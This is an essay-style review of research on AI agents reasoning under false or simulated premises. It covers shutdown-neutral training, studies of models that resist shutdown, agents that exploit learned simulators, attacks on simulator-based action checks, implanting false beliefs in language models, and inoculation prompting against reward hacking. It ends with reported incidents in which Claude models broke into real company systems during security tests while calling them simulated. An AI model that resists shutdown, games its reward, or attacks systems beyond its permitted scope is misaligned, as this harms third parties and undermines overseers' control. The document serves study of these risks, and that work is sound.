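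These results suggest that agents can learn to be neutral about length and stay neutral in new grids. They are much weaker evidence that such agents would allow shutdown in the wider world. In the grid, no one tries to stop the agent, and the agent has no way to deceive anyone. The step from choosing randomly in a grid to never giving something up to run longer also depends on Thornley's argument.

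### Is the protection worth its price?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the usefulness score leaves out a loss. An agent gets full marks for collecting the coin worth 2 in a short game, though a longer game would have let it collect the one worth 4. Because it chooses between the two games at random, it averages 3. If the further coin were worth 1,000, it would average 501 while an ordinary agent would collect 1,000, so the loss has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins is closer to what people normally mean by usefulness, but an agent that maximised it would always choose the longer game.

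Thorstad compares the agent to a man who argues that he shouldn't pay his taxes. Either he will go to jail or he won't, and in both cases he would rather have kept the money. He ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison, about paying a shady character $10 to protect a parked car. The owner should pay, because she would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windscreen. The agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

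That answer shows that the agent is not irrational, but its user may still lose out. An agent that follows Thornley's rule would not pay a dollar to renew the server it runs on, even if its user would gladly have paid. The user would have to renew the server or, if the agent's training allowed it, tell the agent not to count the expiry as shutdown.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training, and Thorstad thinks the case for expecting this is incomplete. Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent will try to prevent shutdown whenever it prefers what would happen if it kept running. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares at all about people should take an urgent request to stop as a sign that carrying on may be disastrous, and might then want to stop. Thornley's proposal is meant for agents whose goals are badly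 wrong, and these agents might not care about people. Thorstad replies that an agent can fail to do everything people want and still heed a warning of catastrophe.

Experiments on current models have not settled this. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) kept solving problems in 88 to 95 per cent of trials after learning that the next step would shut them down. When instructed to allow shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2 per cent of trials, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply. A newer test, *ShutdownMod* (2026), inserts a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work and lets the agent check that the request is genuine before deciding whether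 to stop. Some agents that carried on said they put their task first.

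## Agents trained inside a learned simulator

Holtman's designer makes the planning model inaccurate on purpose, but planning models in machine learning are more often inaccurate by accident, because a program learned them from limited experience. Engineers use them anyway because practice in the real world can be slow, expensive or dangerous. A half-trained robot arm, for example, breaks things, and someone has to reset the objects after every attempt.

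The method starts with a record of what happened when an agent or a person acted in the real environment. A program, called a world model, learns from this record to predict the result of each action. To practise, the agent chooses an action, the model predicts the result, and the agent chooses again from there. A training algorithm reinforces the choices that led to good predicted results. Engineers then run the resulting policy in the real environment, even though the agent learned it from imagined consequences.

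Training an agent inside a learned simulator assumes that the world behaves as the simulator predicts. Engineers know that this is false in places, though usually not which places, and the policy may have no way to detect that it is false at all.

### Real and imagined steps in one estimate

In 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced Dyna, a family of programs that switch constantly between acting and imagining. He accepted, in the abstract of *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, that learned models are often incorrect. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, sets out the loop. The program decides whether the next step will be real or hypothetical. In a real step it acts in the world, and in a hypothetical one it asks the model what would happen. It then revises its estimates of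 how good its actions are. One version uses the rule

*Q*(*x*, *a*) ← *Q*(*x*, *a*) + β × (*r* + γ × *e*(*y*) − *Q*(*x*, *a*)),

where *Q*(*x*, *a*) is the estimated value of action *a* in situation *x*, *r* is the reward, *y* is the next situation, *e*(*y*) is the value of the best action there, γ discounts later rewards, and β sets how far the estimate moves.

The rule is the same whether *r* and *y* came from the world or from the model. If β is 0.5, the old estimate is 4 and the new result is worth 10, the estimate becomes 7 in either case. The program treats real and hypothetical steps differently only in that it updates its model after real ones and not after hypothetical ones. This stops the model from learning from its own predictions. The value estimates keep no record of their source, so they lack the tags that Cosmides and Tooby think human memories carry.

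Mixing real and imagined experience makes learning much faster. Sutton tested Dyna in a small maze with a reward only at the goal. Without imagined steps, an early trip through the maze taught the program just one more step of the route. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, it usually found the shortest path by its fourth trip.

Real experience can also correct the model, but only where the agent goes. The agent discovers the mistake when it tries to collect a reward that the model wrongly predicted, but it may never try a route that the model wrongly predicts is useless. Sutton opened a shortcut in a maze after his programs had learned a longer path, and two of the three versions never found it. The five-and-ten program was stuck for a similar reason.

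The version that found the shortcut added a bonus of ε√*n* to the reward for an action, where *n* is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in the actual maze and ε is a small constant. Because the bonus also counted in imagined steps, the agent could plan a long trip to check a part of the maze it had not visited recently. While the maze stayed the same, the agent earned slightly less than it could have.

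### Learning Doom in a dream

Dyna keeps collecting real experience while it learns, but in *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy entirely on imagined experience. The task, from the video game Doom, was to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters on the far side of a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

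The training data came from 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. One neural network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A third, much smaller program, the controller, chose the moves. An evolutionary algorithm searched for the controller that survived longest in the predicted game. This game had the same interface as the real one, so the controller could play either without modification.

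In early attempts, the controller found a way to cheat. In some games, its movements kept the simulator's monsters from ever firing. When a fireball did start to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes in its retelling that players cannot put out fireballs in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber made this harder by adding randomness. Their predictor gives a probability distribution over what happens next, and a setting called the temperature controls how much the samples from that distribution vary. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

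| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did. The controller trained there survived almost to the end of the simulated game, but in the real game it averaged 193, slightly worse than the 210 averaged by a player moving at random. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the real game, and the controller trained there did better in the real game, where it averaged 1,092, than in training. Scores varied widely from game to game, with a standard deviation of 556 for this best controller, but that is smaller than the gap between the two controllers' averages.

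A temperature of 0.10 gave the highest simulated score but the worst score in the real game, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to test agents there to find out which simulator was most useful.

### Why training finds the errors

A simulator can be right about nearly every policy and still mislead a program that searches for the best one. Write the simulated value of a policy π as

*V*_sim(π) = *V*_real(π) + *e*(π),

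where *e*(π) is the simulator's error. The search picks the policy with the highest *V*_sim. A policy can reach the top because it is good or because the simulator overrates it, so the winner's error tends to be positive, even if the errors average zero over all policies.

Suppose every policy is really worth 5, but the simulator rates one in a hundred at 25. An engineer who tests one policy at random will probably get an accurate rating. A program that tries ten and keeps the one rated highest has about a 10 per cent chance of picking an overrated policy. If it tries a thousand, it is almost certain to pick one. More training therefore makes the problem worse, even though the rising simulated score looks like progress. Unlike Yudkowsky's shadowself, the policy doesn't need to want to deceive anyone, because selection alone produces the exploit.

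In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain why errors also grow during training. The model predicts each picture from pictures it has already generated, so a small early mistake affects everything after it. If every step had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, about two-thirds of 40-step sequences would be free of mistakes, compared with fewer than one in a hundred 500-step sequences. As the policy learns, it also starts to choose actions that are rare in the recordings, so the model has had few examples of them to learn from.

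In the Doom experiment, the controller had a further advantage because it could read the predictor's internal state as well as the predicted picture. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

### Keeping the policy where the model is reliable

Noise helps prevent exploits that depend on a precise sequence of predictions, because the sequence seldom repeats. It does little against an error that the model makes every time, and too much noise leaves the agent unable to learn.

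Another remedy is to train an ensemble, which is a group of models trained on the same record from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree in situations that the record covers well and to differ in others, so the spread of predictions gives a rough measure of uncertainty. The training algorithm can then subtract a penalty proportional to this spread from each plan's average score. Suppose the scores from three models are 8, 8 and 8 for an ordinary plan, and 20, 5 and 2 for an exploit. The exploit has the higher average, 9. If the penalty is half the difference between the highest and lowest scores, the exploit's score drops to 0 and the ordinary plan's stays at 8.

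Unlike Sutton's bonus, which rewards uncertainty, this penalty discourages it. The difference makes sense because Sutton's agent can explore the environment to reduce its uncertainty. An agent that has to learn without acting in the real world can't do this, so it does better to avoid situations where its models are uncertain. The penalty fails when all the models make the same mistake, which is quite possible because they learned from the same data. Ha and Schmidhuber likewise thought that models that estimate their own uncertainty help only to some extent.

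Recent robotics work uses several forms of this idea. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls the problem model exploitation and recommends letting imagined experience change a policy only where the model has adequate support. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a separate program to detect hallucinations, predictions that look plausible but would not come true. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) describes other methods that use reliability estimates to control how much an imagined outcome affects the policy.

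Jiang and colleagues instead shorten the imagined sequences, starting many of them from recorded situations close to where the current policy fails, so that the model has fewer steps in which to drift. They also update the model partway through, using new attempts by the improved policy. On the LIBERO robot tasks, this raised average success from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent for a policy that started with very few demonstrations. An earlier method without these precautions reached 50.9 per cent and made no progress on the longest tasks. When the policy practised directly in LIBERO, with as many attempts as the other methods used to build their models, it reached only 44.6 per cent. LIBERO is itself a hand-written simulator, so these figures show transfer from a learned simulator to a more accurate one.

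### Diamonds without playing

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) took training in imagination much further with Dreamer 4, an agent for the video game Minecraft. Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An earlier Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds by playing the game for up to 100 million steps. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, without playing the game itself during training.

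Hafner and colleagues then ran the agent in 1,000 real games of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent, or about seven games. They also built a second agent from a general vision and language model and trained it to imitate the same recordings. That agent made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of games. The diamonds show that imagined practice can produce a very long chain of correct real actions, though not yet reliably.

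Several parts of the design keep false predictions from shaping the policy. Imagined games begin from recorded situations, and the training algorithm penalises the policy for straying far from a frozen copy that imitates human players. The predictor learns only from an ordinary sample of the recordings. Hafner and colleagues gave the parts that learn to act extra clips of players succeeding, but kept these from the predictor because they could make it too optimistic.

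Hafner and colleagues also hide the agent's current task from the predictor, so that the task can influence predictions only through the agent's actions. In the recordings, people who are trying to mine a diamond often end up with one. If the predictor were given that task as input, it could learn to predict a diamond whatever the agent did. Holtman warned of a similar error in his agents' predictors.

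To test the simulator itself, a person played inside it and tried to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model but only 5 in the best earlier model, partly because the earlier model tended to add large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model still has a context of only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change.

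### Transfer to real robots

Physical robots are a stricter test than games. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started with a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. The policy practised inside a video model for up to 40 steps at a time, while the language model GPT-4o judged from the imagined video whether it had completed the task. It then attempted each of four tasks 50 times on real robots. The table compares its success rates with those of the original policy, which had only imitated demonstrations, and of a version trained in a conventional software simulator.

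| Task | Imitation only | Software simulator | Learned video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The averages are 28.5, 45 and 67.5 per cent. The result is more impressive because the software simulator had included copies of these exact tasks and the video model's training set had not. However, practice in the video model did not improve success at closing the drawer. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a similar gain with another policy, whose average success on four other real-robot tasks rose from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent after training with feedback from a world model.

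Despite these gains, success rates measured in a learned simulator can be inaccurate. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares the predictions of robot world models with results from a physics simulator. The older models tended to show the robot completing grasps that had failed in the physics simulator. A line fitted to their predictions implies that a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed about 9 per cent of the time. An improved model cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

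The program that assigns the reward can also make mistakes. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a classifier checks every generated picture, and an attempt counts as a success if any one of them appears to show the finished task. A policy trained this way could be rewarded for a failed attempt because of a single misleading picture.

### Language models as simulators

Many AI agents work through text, typing commands, searching the web or calling other programs. A language model can simulate such an agent's environment by writing the replies the agent would have received. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a model for this purpose on more than 10 million recorded interactions. All figures that follow are the developers' own.

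In one experiment, an agent learned to use a search engine that existed only in the simulator. The Qwen Team wrote about 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of invented facts, and had the simulator produce search results and web pages to match. The agent could not answer from memory, so it had to learn to search. The team then tested it on a real task, collecting facts from the web and arranging them in tables. Its score for individual entries rose from 34.0 to 50.3 per cent, while the same agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 per cent.

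The agent trained on the simulated search engine may have done better because its exercises were harder in a useful way. The designers told the simulator to withhold full answers from its search results, so the agent had to open pages and read them. Over training, the number of pages it opened per task rose from 2.5 to 4. The agent trained on the live engine often found what it needed in the search results, and the number of pages it opened fell to 1.5. The result therefore does not show that simulated search engines are better for training in general.

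The fictional worlds were also meant to keep the agent from believing what the simulator made up. A simulator that imitates the real web will invent plausible facts about real things, and the agent may later treat them as true. The Qwen Team argues that invented facts with no real counterpart can't be confused with knowledge of the world, so the agent can learn the habit of checking several sources without retaining the fiction as fact. Better search scores show that the agent kept the habit, but not whether it also came to believe some of the invented facts. Some of the fictions were close to reality, such as a ranking of smartphones for 2029 that combined real brands with invented models.

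Simulating software tools was more difficult. On a test involving 32 applications, an agent's success rate fell from 32.4 to 31.5 per cent after practice in an unguided simulation. It rose to 36.1 per cent when the designers gave the simulator a detailed description of each environment's hidden state and obstacles to introduce, such as errors and incomplete results.

The hidden state matters because the effects of an action may show up much later. In an example from *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent deletes a file and gets no reply. If it tries to read the file many turns later, the simulator must return an error. Long and colleagues have a second AI agent play the role of the environment and keep a written record of what is true in the current session. This second agent also consults recordings of earlier sessions and marks each item as supporting,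 uncertain, or useful only for its format, so that it doesn't treat a file as present just because it existed in an earlier session. Actions that an agent chose in this simulation were more often valid when Long and colleagues replayed them in the real environment.

*EnvSimBench* (2026) measures how well language models reproduce environments whose rules are written down. Most workplaces also have many unstated rules, and the paper cautions that a good result may not carry over to such environments.

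### Checking an action before taking it

An agent can also use a simulator after training, to preview a command before running it. If the predicted result looks harmless, the agent runs the command. The simulation then directly controls a real action, and a single wrong prediction may cause irreversible damage.

In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) studied whether an attacker could exploit an agent's reliance on a learned simulator. In some test categories, they made the simulator predict the wrong outcome in up to 95 per cent of cases. An agent relying on those predictions could approve a harmful action or reveal private information. The cases were chosen to defeat the simulator, so the figure doesn't measure how often simulator checks fail in ordinary use.

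A simulator's average accuracy is a poor guide to how safely it can be used as a check. Training a policy finds the model's errors by accident, but an attacker looks for them deliberately and needs only one that works. Imgrund and colleagues expect better models to fix some of the weaknesses they found, but think others are inherent in any approximate model of a computer system. They think their recommended precautions can limit the damage but not fully protect the agent.

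## Language models given premises they know to be false

A language model often knows that a premise is false, whereas an agent trained in a learned simulator usually cannot tell where the simulator is wrong. For example, a model asked what would follow if gravity weakened with the cube of distance has already learned from many textbooks that gravity weakens with the square. To answer well, it has to reason from the inverse-cube law while still believing the inverse-square law, and return to the inverse-square law when the next question is about real planets.

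### Premises in the prompt

Suppose a user tells a model to assume that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and asks which river is nearest to it. The answer should be the Tiber. To reach it, the model has to set aside one stored fact, that the tower is in Paris, and use another, that the Tiber runs through Rome. In Nichols and Stich's account of pretend play, a mechanism called the UpDater does this.

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested models on problems that require combining a false premise with knowledge from training over several steps. The models generally did poorly and often relied only on that knowledge, which in the example would give the Seine. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) with false premises was not a simple fix, because it often damaged the models' stored knowledge of the real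 world.

*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) measures how often real-world knowledge interferes with models' reasoning. Models were told to use only the premises of each logic problem and ignore whether they were true. On average, they solved 72 per cent of problems whose premises agreed with what they had learned, but only 58 per cent of those whose premises contradicted it. If the two sets were otherwise equally hard, the conflict caused about a third of the mistakes on the second set (14 out of every 42). The gap was 20 percentage points for Qwen-2-72B, one of the strongest models tested, though it dates from 2024 and newer models may well do better. The proposed remedy is to ask the model whether the premises match its knowledge before giving it the problem.

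In these mistakes, the model uses a fact about the real world when reasoning under the hypothesis, as the agent in the five-and-ten problem used its knowledge of its own choice. The mistakes do not show whether the false premise also affects the model's reasoning outside the hypothesis.

### Three ways to implant a claim

Much of the evidence about false premises affecting a model's reasoning outside the task where they were given comes from researchers who want to implant false beliefs for safety tests, for example to see how a model behaves under the false belief that nobody is testing it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of implanting a claim, using 24 false claims and, for most tests, Llama 3.3 70B. Some claims concerned events after the model's training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them. Others were plausible technical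 falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The hardest to implant, which the paper calls egregious, included the inverse cube law of gravity.

The easiest method is to put the claim in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Another language model, Claude, wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. Mechanistic editing changes the numbers inside the network that link a subject to a fact, such as cakes to an oven temperature of 350°F. In synthetic document fine-tuning, the model trains on 40,000 invented articles, papers and textbook passages written as if the claim were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

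Slocum and colleagues then measured how deeply the model had absorbed each claim. Some tests required it to use the claim without being asked about it. A model that has absorbed the claim that cakes bake at 450°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven, and allow for extra wear when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. In other tests, the researchers put the model under pressure by telling it that it had just been trained on something false, or by having a second model argue with it over four turns. They also examined its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

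On the indirect tests, the prompted model generally wrote code and made estimates as though the claim were true, unless the claim was egregious. Under pressure, it often abandoned the claim. It resembled Bratman's builder, who assumes the highest costs when planning but would not bet on them. Claims implanted by training on invented documents were more robust. Models trained this way usually defended the claims in debate, citing details from the documents, and longer reasoning made little difference. One model's reasoning about cakes included the common advice to bake at 350°F, but the model still chose 450°F. Mechanistic editing rarely produced a coherent belief.

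Training on documents did not always make a model's answers consistent. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It seems to have accepted the law for one kind of task without believing it in every context.

The evidence from activations is more mixed. Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. A probe trained on general knowledge usually classified implanted claims as true, whether they had been implanted with prompts or documents. The researchers then trained a stricter probe on implanted falsehoods, implanted truths and other facts, and tested it on a subject it had not seen. This probe detected most of the falsehoods, including the prompted ones, and missed only the most plausible of those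 implanted with documents.

Slocum and colleagues conclude that a prompted model "knows" the claims are false. They also caution that a difference that a probe detects does not necessarily mean disbelief, because the probe may be responding to something else, such as the surprised tone of many synthetic documents. The strict probe responded partly to a feature that is active in hypothetical scenarios, so the network may represent some implanted claims somewhat like suppositions.

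### Could a model pass by pretending?

A model that was only pretending to believe a claim could pass many of these tests. Slocum and colleagues told a model that a claim was false and instructed it to pretend the claim was true. The model scored well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions although it presumably didn't believe the claim, so a good score on those questions cannot distinguish belief from pretence. It did poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. Models trained on documents mostly kept their scores under such scrutiny, so Slocum and colleagues infer that these models were not simply pretending.

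This inference assumes that a pretender stops when someone challenges it, but a model might treat the challenge as part of the pretense. The risk grows when researchers use the same tests to improve their methods, because they may select for more persistent pretenders. Researchers could ask a question where a false answer would hurt the user, which would give a model trained to avoid harm a reason to stop pretending. But a model might refuse out of caution even if it believed the claim, just as the CIA officer's colleagues took precautions against a man they may have thought innocent. It might also keep pretending despite the harm.

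Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, use a stricter measure. They put a false fact in a marked part of the system prompt, and count an answer as showing belief only if the model acts on the fact without naming the prompt as its source in either the answer or its written reasoning. By this measure, the small model Qwen3-8B showed belief in only 9 per cent of its answers to simple questions. When it went along with a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from, which resembles Cosmides and Tooby's source tags. Sutradhar and Roger also used a tool that translates activations into words, and it produced words such as "false" and "wrong" more often when the model processed text based on a false fact than when the prompt contained no such fact.

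They then trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the marked place. After training on 100 facts, the model showed belief in 65 per cent of its answers about facts it had not trained on, and after 10,000 facts it did so in 86 per cent. The training had largely removed the source tag, and the model's activations no longer marked a false fact as false. In one answer the model used a false fact while debugging code, made up authorities to support it, and dismissed the truth as outdated.

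When a user questioned the answer and then said that authoritative sources contradicted it, this model abandoned the answer more often than models trained on documents about a single claim. Sutradhar and Roger raised its scores by rewarding it for not mentioning the prompt, but they admit that training against their own measure makes the measure harder to trust. The model was better at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or the made-up Ondari River. The models trained on a single claim lost much of this ability, even for things unrelated to the falsehood implanted in them.

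### Training on text marked as false

Labeling training documents as false only partly prevents a model from believing them. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every synthetic document, saying that someone had inserted the document to make models believe something false. A longer version also specified which parts were false, and another gave the document's origin as "Makebelievistan". All of these weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warnings and said no. Training on the documents still changed what the models said about the world, much as the label "not sodium cyanide" still put people off drinking sugar water.

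Slocum and colleagues found a label that worked when they replaced the documents with conversations and began each one with a system prompt saying that the facts were false but the model must pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model no longer gave the false claims. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents helped only partly. The researchers suggest that the training changed whatever the model uses for playing a role, without changing its sincere answers. This is a conjecture, since they did not trace the changes inside the network.

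Advance notice of the false claims cannot be the whole explanation, because the longer warning also summarised them. One difference is that the instruction to pretend covers the whole conversation, like the quotation marks in Leslie's account of a game, whereas a warning appears once, before hundreds of words that state the claim plainly in the style of a real article.

The wording of a label also seems to matter. *gabeorosan's shortform* reports fine-tuning experiments from 2026 in which plainly stating that the document below was false had little effect on whether models believed it. Belief fell significantly when the label attributed the text to a known fiction author or had a credible expert deny it. gabeorosan guesses that models respond better to framings that resemble those in their original training. These are one person's informal experiments, but they are consistent with the fact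 that models train on many novels without coming to treat places like Hogwarts as real.

### Asking for a behaviour to prevent it

Developers face a similar problem with behaviour, because training examples often teach something unwanted along with something useful, and separating the two can take a lot of work. In October 2025, two groups described a solution called inoculation prompting, which works rather like the instruction to pretend. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, trains the model as usual, and leaves the request out afterwards.

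Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. With no added instruction in the training prompts, the model went on to answer other questions in capitalised Spanish too. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English, often in capitals. When they instead included an instruction to use capitals, it later answered in Spanish without capitals.

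Training changes a network most where the examples surprise it. In the simplest case, a choice between two answers, the push towards the answer in the data is proportional to

1 − *p*,

where *p* is the probability the model already gives that answer. Suppose it would answer in Spanish with probability 0.01 without the added sentence and 0.95 with it. The push towards Spanish is then 0.99 without the sentence and 0.05 with it, about 20 times smaller. The sentence says nothing about capitals, so the model still has to learn those.

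Tan and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind and tested it by teaching a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well in the training prompts as the plain instruction to speak Spanish. Another character, Alice, wrote in capitals, and "You are Alice" worked less well as a substitute for asking for capitals.

If this explanation is right, the prompts that produce the unwanted behaviour most strongly before training should be the best at preventing the model from learning it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. In the fifth, no prompt produced the behaviour before training, yet several still worked. They think this model did not follow the prompts because it had never been trained to follow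 instructions, but that does not explain why the prompts prevented the learning.

That fifth case involved reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. Wichers and colleagues trained a model only on programs that passed a visible test by returning its expected answer and failed on other inputs, with prompts that asked for such programs. With two of the four prompts, the model later wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. It had apparently learned how to lay out code and follow a request without learning to cheat.

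Models trained to write insecure code sometimes become hostile or deceptive in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues almost eliminated this effect in three sets of training data by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the prompts, though the model still wrote insecure code. A control prompt that mentioned code but not its flaws did not help, so the content of the premise matters. Like Yudkowsky's AI with its shadowself, the model processes a false premise about its own character, and its developers hope that it will not be malicious when the premise is removed.

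### Where the behaviour goes

Inoculation seems to tie much of the unwanted behaviour to certain contexts instead of removing it. Tan and colleagues found that later prompts could bring it back, and were surprised that "You write secure code" was one of them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) searched for such triggers systematically in *Conditional misalignment*. They found that the inoculation prompt itself set off misaligned answers, as did harmless prompts of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. The behaviour was less common when the model had been trained on its own answers, or on answers that included reasoning, but it did not disappear.

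Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern when they diluted bad examples with good ones. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. The bad behaviour had spread from fish recipes to other questions about the sea, so a safety test that didn't mention the sea would have missed it.

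*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compares ordinary inoculation with a "stratified" version that does not inoculate everything. It tests both under six kinds of prompt that do not ask for the unwanted trait, including prompts that negate the request for it or share keywords with that request. The trait appeared less often on average with the stratified version in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 33 of them.

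Finding a suitable prompt can be difficult. In the experiments on emergent misalignment in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the prompts often failed to produce the intended bad behaviour, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests. An instruction to play a villainous adviser produced more of it. Small changes in wording can also matter. When Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers, adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

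### Can a belief do the work of a prompt?

These inoculation experiments measure behaviour. Tan and colleagues did not need to know whether the model believed that it always spoke Spanish, since the method works if the sentence makes Spanish less surprising. Jose and Stastny (2026) asked in *Shallow Beliefs* whether a belief could replace the prompt. If a model already believed that reward hacking was acceptable, learning to cheat might not make it worse in other ways, even when someone else controlled the training.

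Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then passed belief tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues. It stated the new view, applied it to related tasks and defended it in debate, and it rated its own cheating more favourably. They then trained the model by trial and error on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that cheating was the way to score.

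Jose and Stastny averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would frame a colleague for a violation. Models that learned to cheat without any precaution scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs. Those that had first read the documents were more misaligned, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs. Models trained with an inoculation prompt, which told them that cheating was acceptable in this case, scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that another group, working with different models, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts.

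So a claim in a prompt controlled what the model learned better than a claim the model appeared to believe, even though prompted claims had seemed shallow in the earlier tests. Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to break an existing association between cheating and bad character, and may have strengthened it instead. Documents could create a new association, however. When they linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat also adopted those views.

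The prompt may also have worked because it specified what was wanted in the task at hand, while the documents only gave a general opinion about cheating. A model might sincerely hold that opinion and still learn the wrong lesson from thousands of attempts in which nobody had asked it to cheat. On this reading the belief was real but irrelevant, whereas on Jose and Stastny's it may never have been very deep. The belief tests cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both are consistent with the model passing them. For the same reason, a model's agreement that its environment is simulated would be weak evidence of how it will act there.

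## AI models that attacked real systems while calling them simulated

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. The prompts had mislabelled real systems as simulated, telling the models that they were in a simulation without internet access when they could reach the internet. In most of the earlier cases, the agent or its designer knew that the premise was false, but these models were told it was true and then saw a great deal of evidence against it. Two of them kept calling their surroundings simulated while they attacked, and Anthropic has since tried to find out whether they believed it.

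### Four exercises

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies left the exercise machines connected to the internet. The prompts didn't limit where the model could look for the flag. The models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in released versions, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

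Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

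In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it widened its search and found a real company with nearly the same name. It wrote that this was a real website with real users, then broke in, copied user records and deleted an account. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the exercise network. The model attacked the same company in three more runs of the exercise, and it did not stop in any of them on the grounds that the target was real.

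Claude Mythos 5 found a document showing that a fictional company's staff would install a certain package from PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package did not exist, so the model decided to publish a harmful one under that name. It noticed early on that the registry looked real, and wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay. It then decided that it was probably on a simulated internet, partly because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the websites' identities and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

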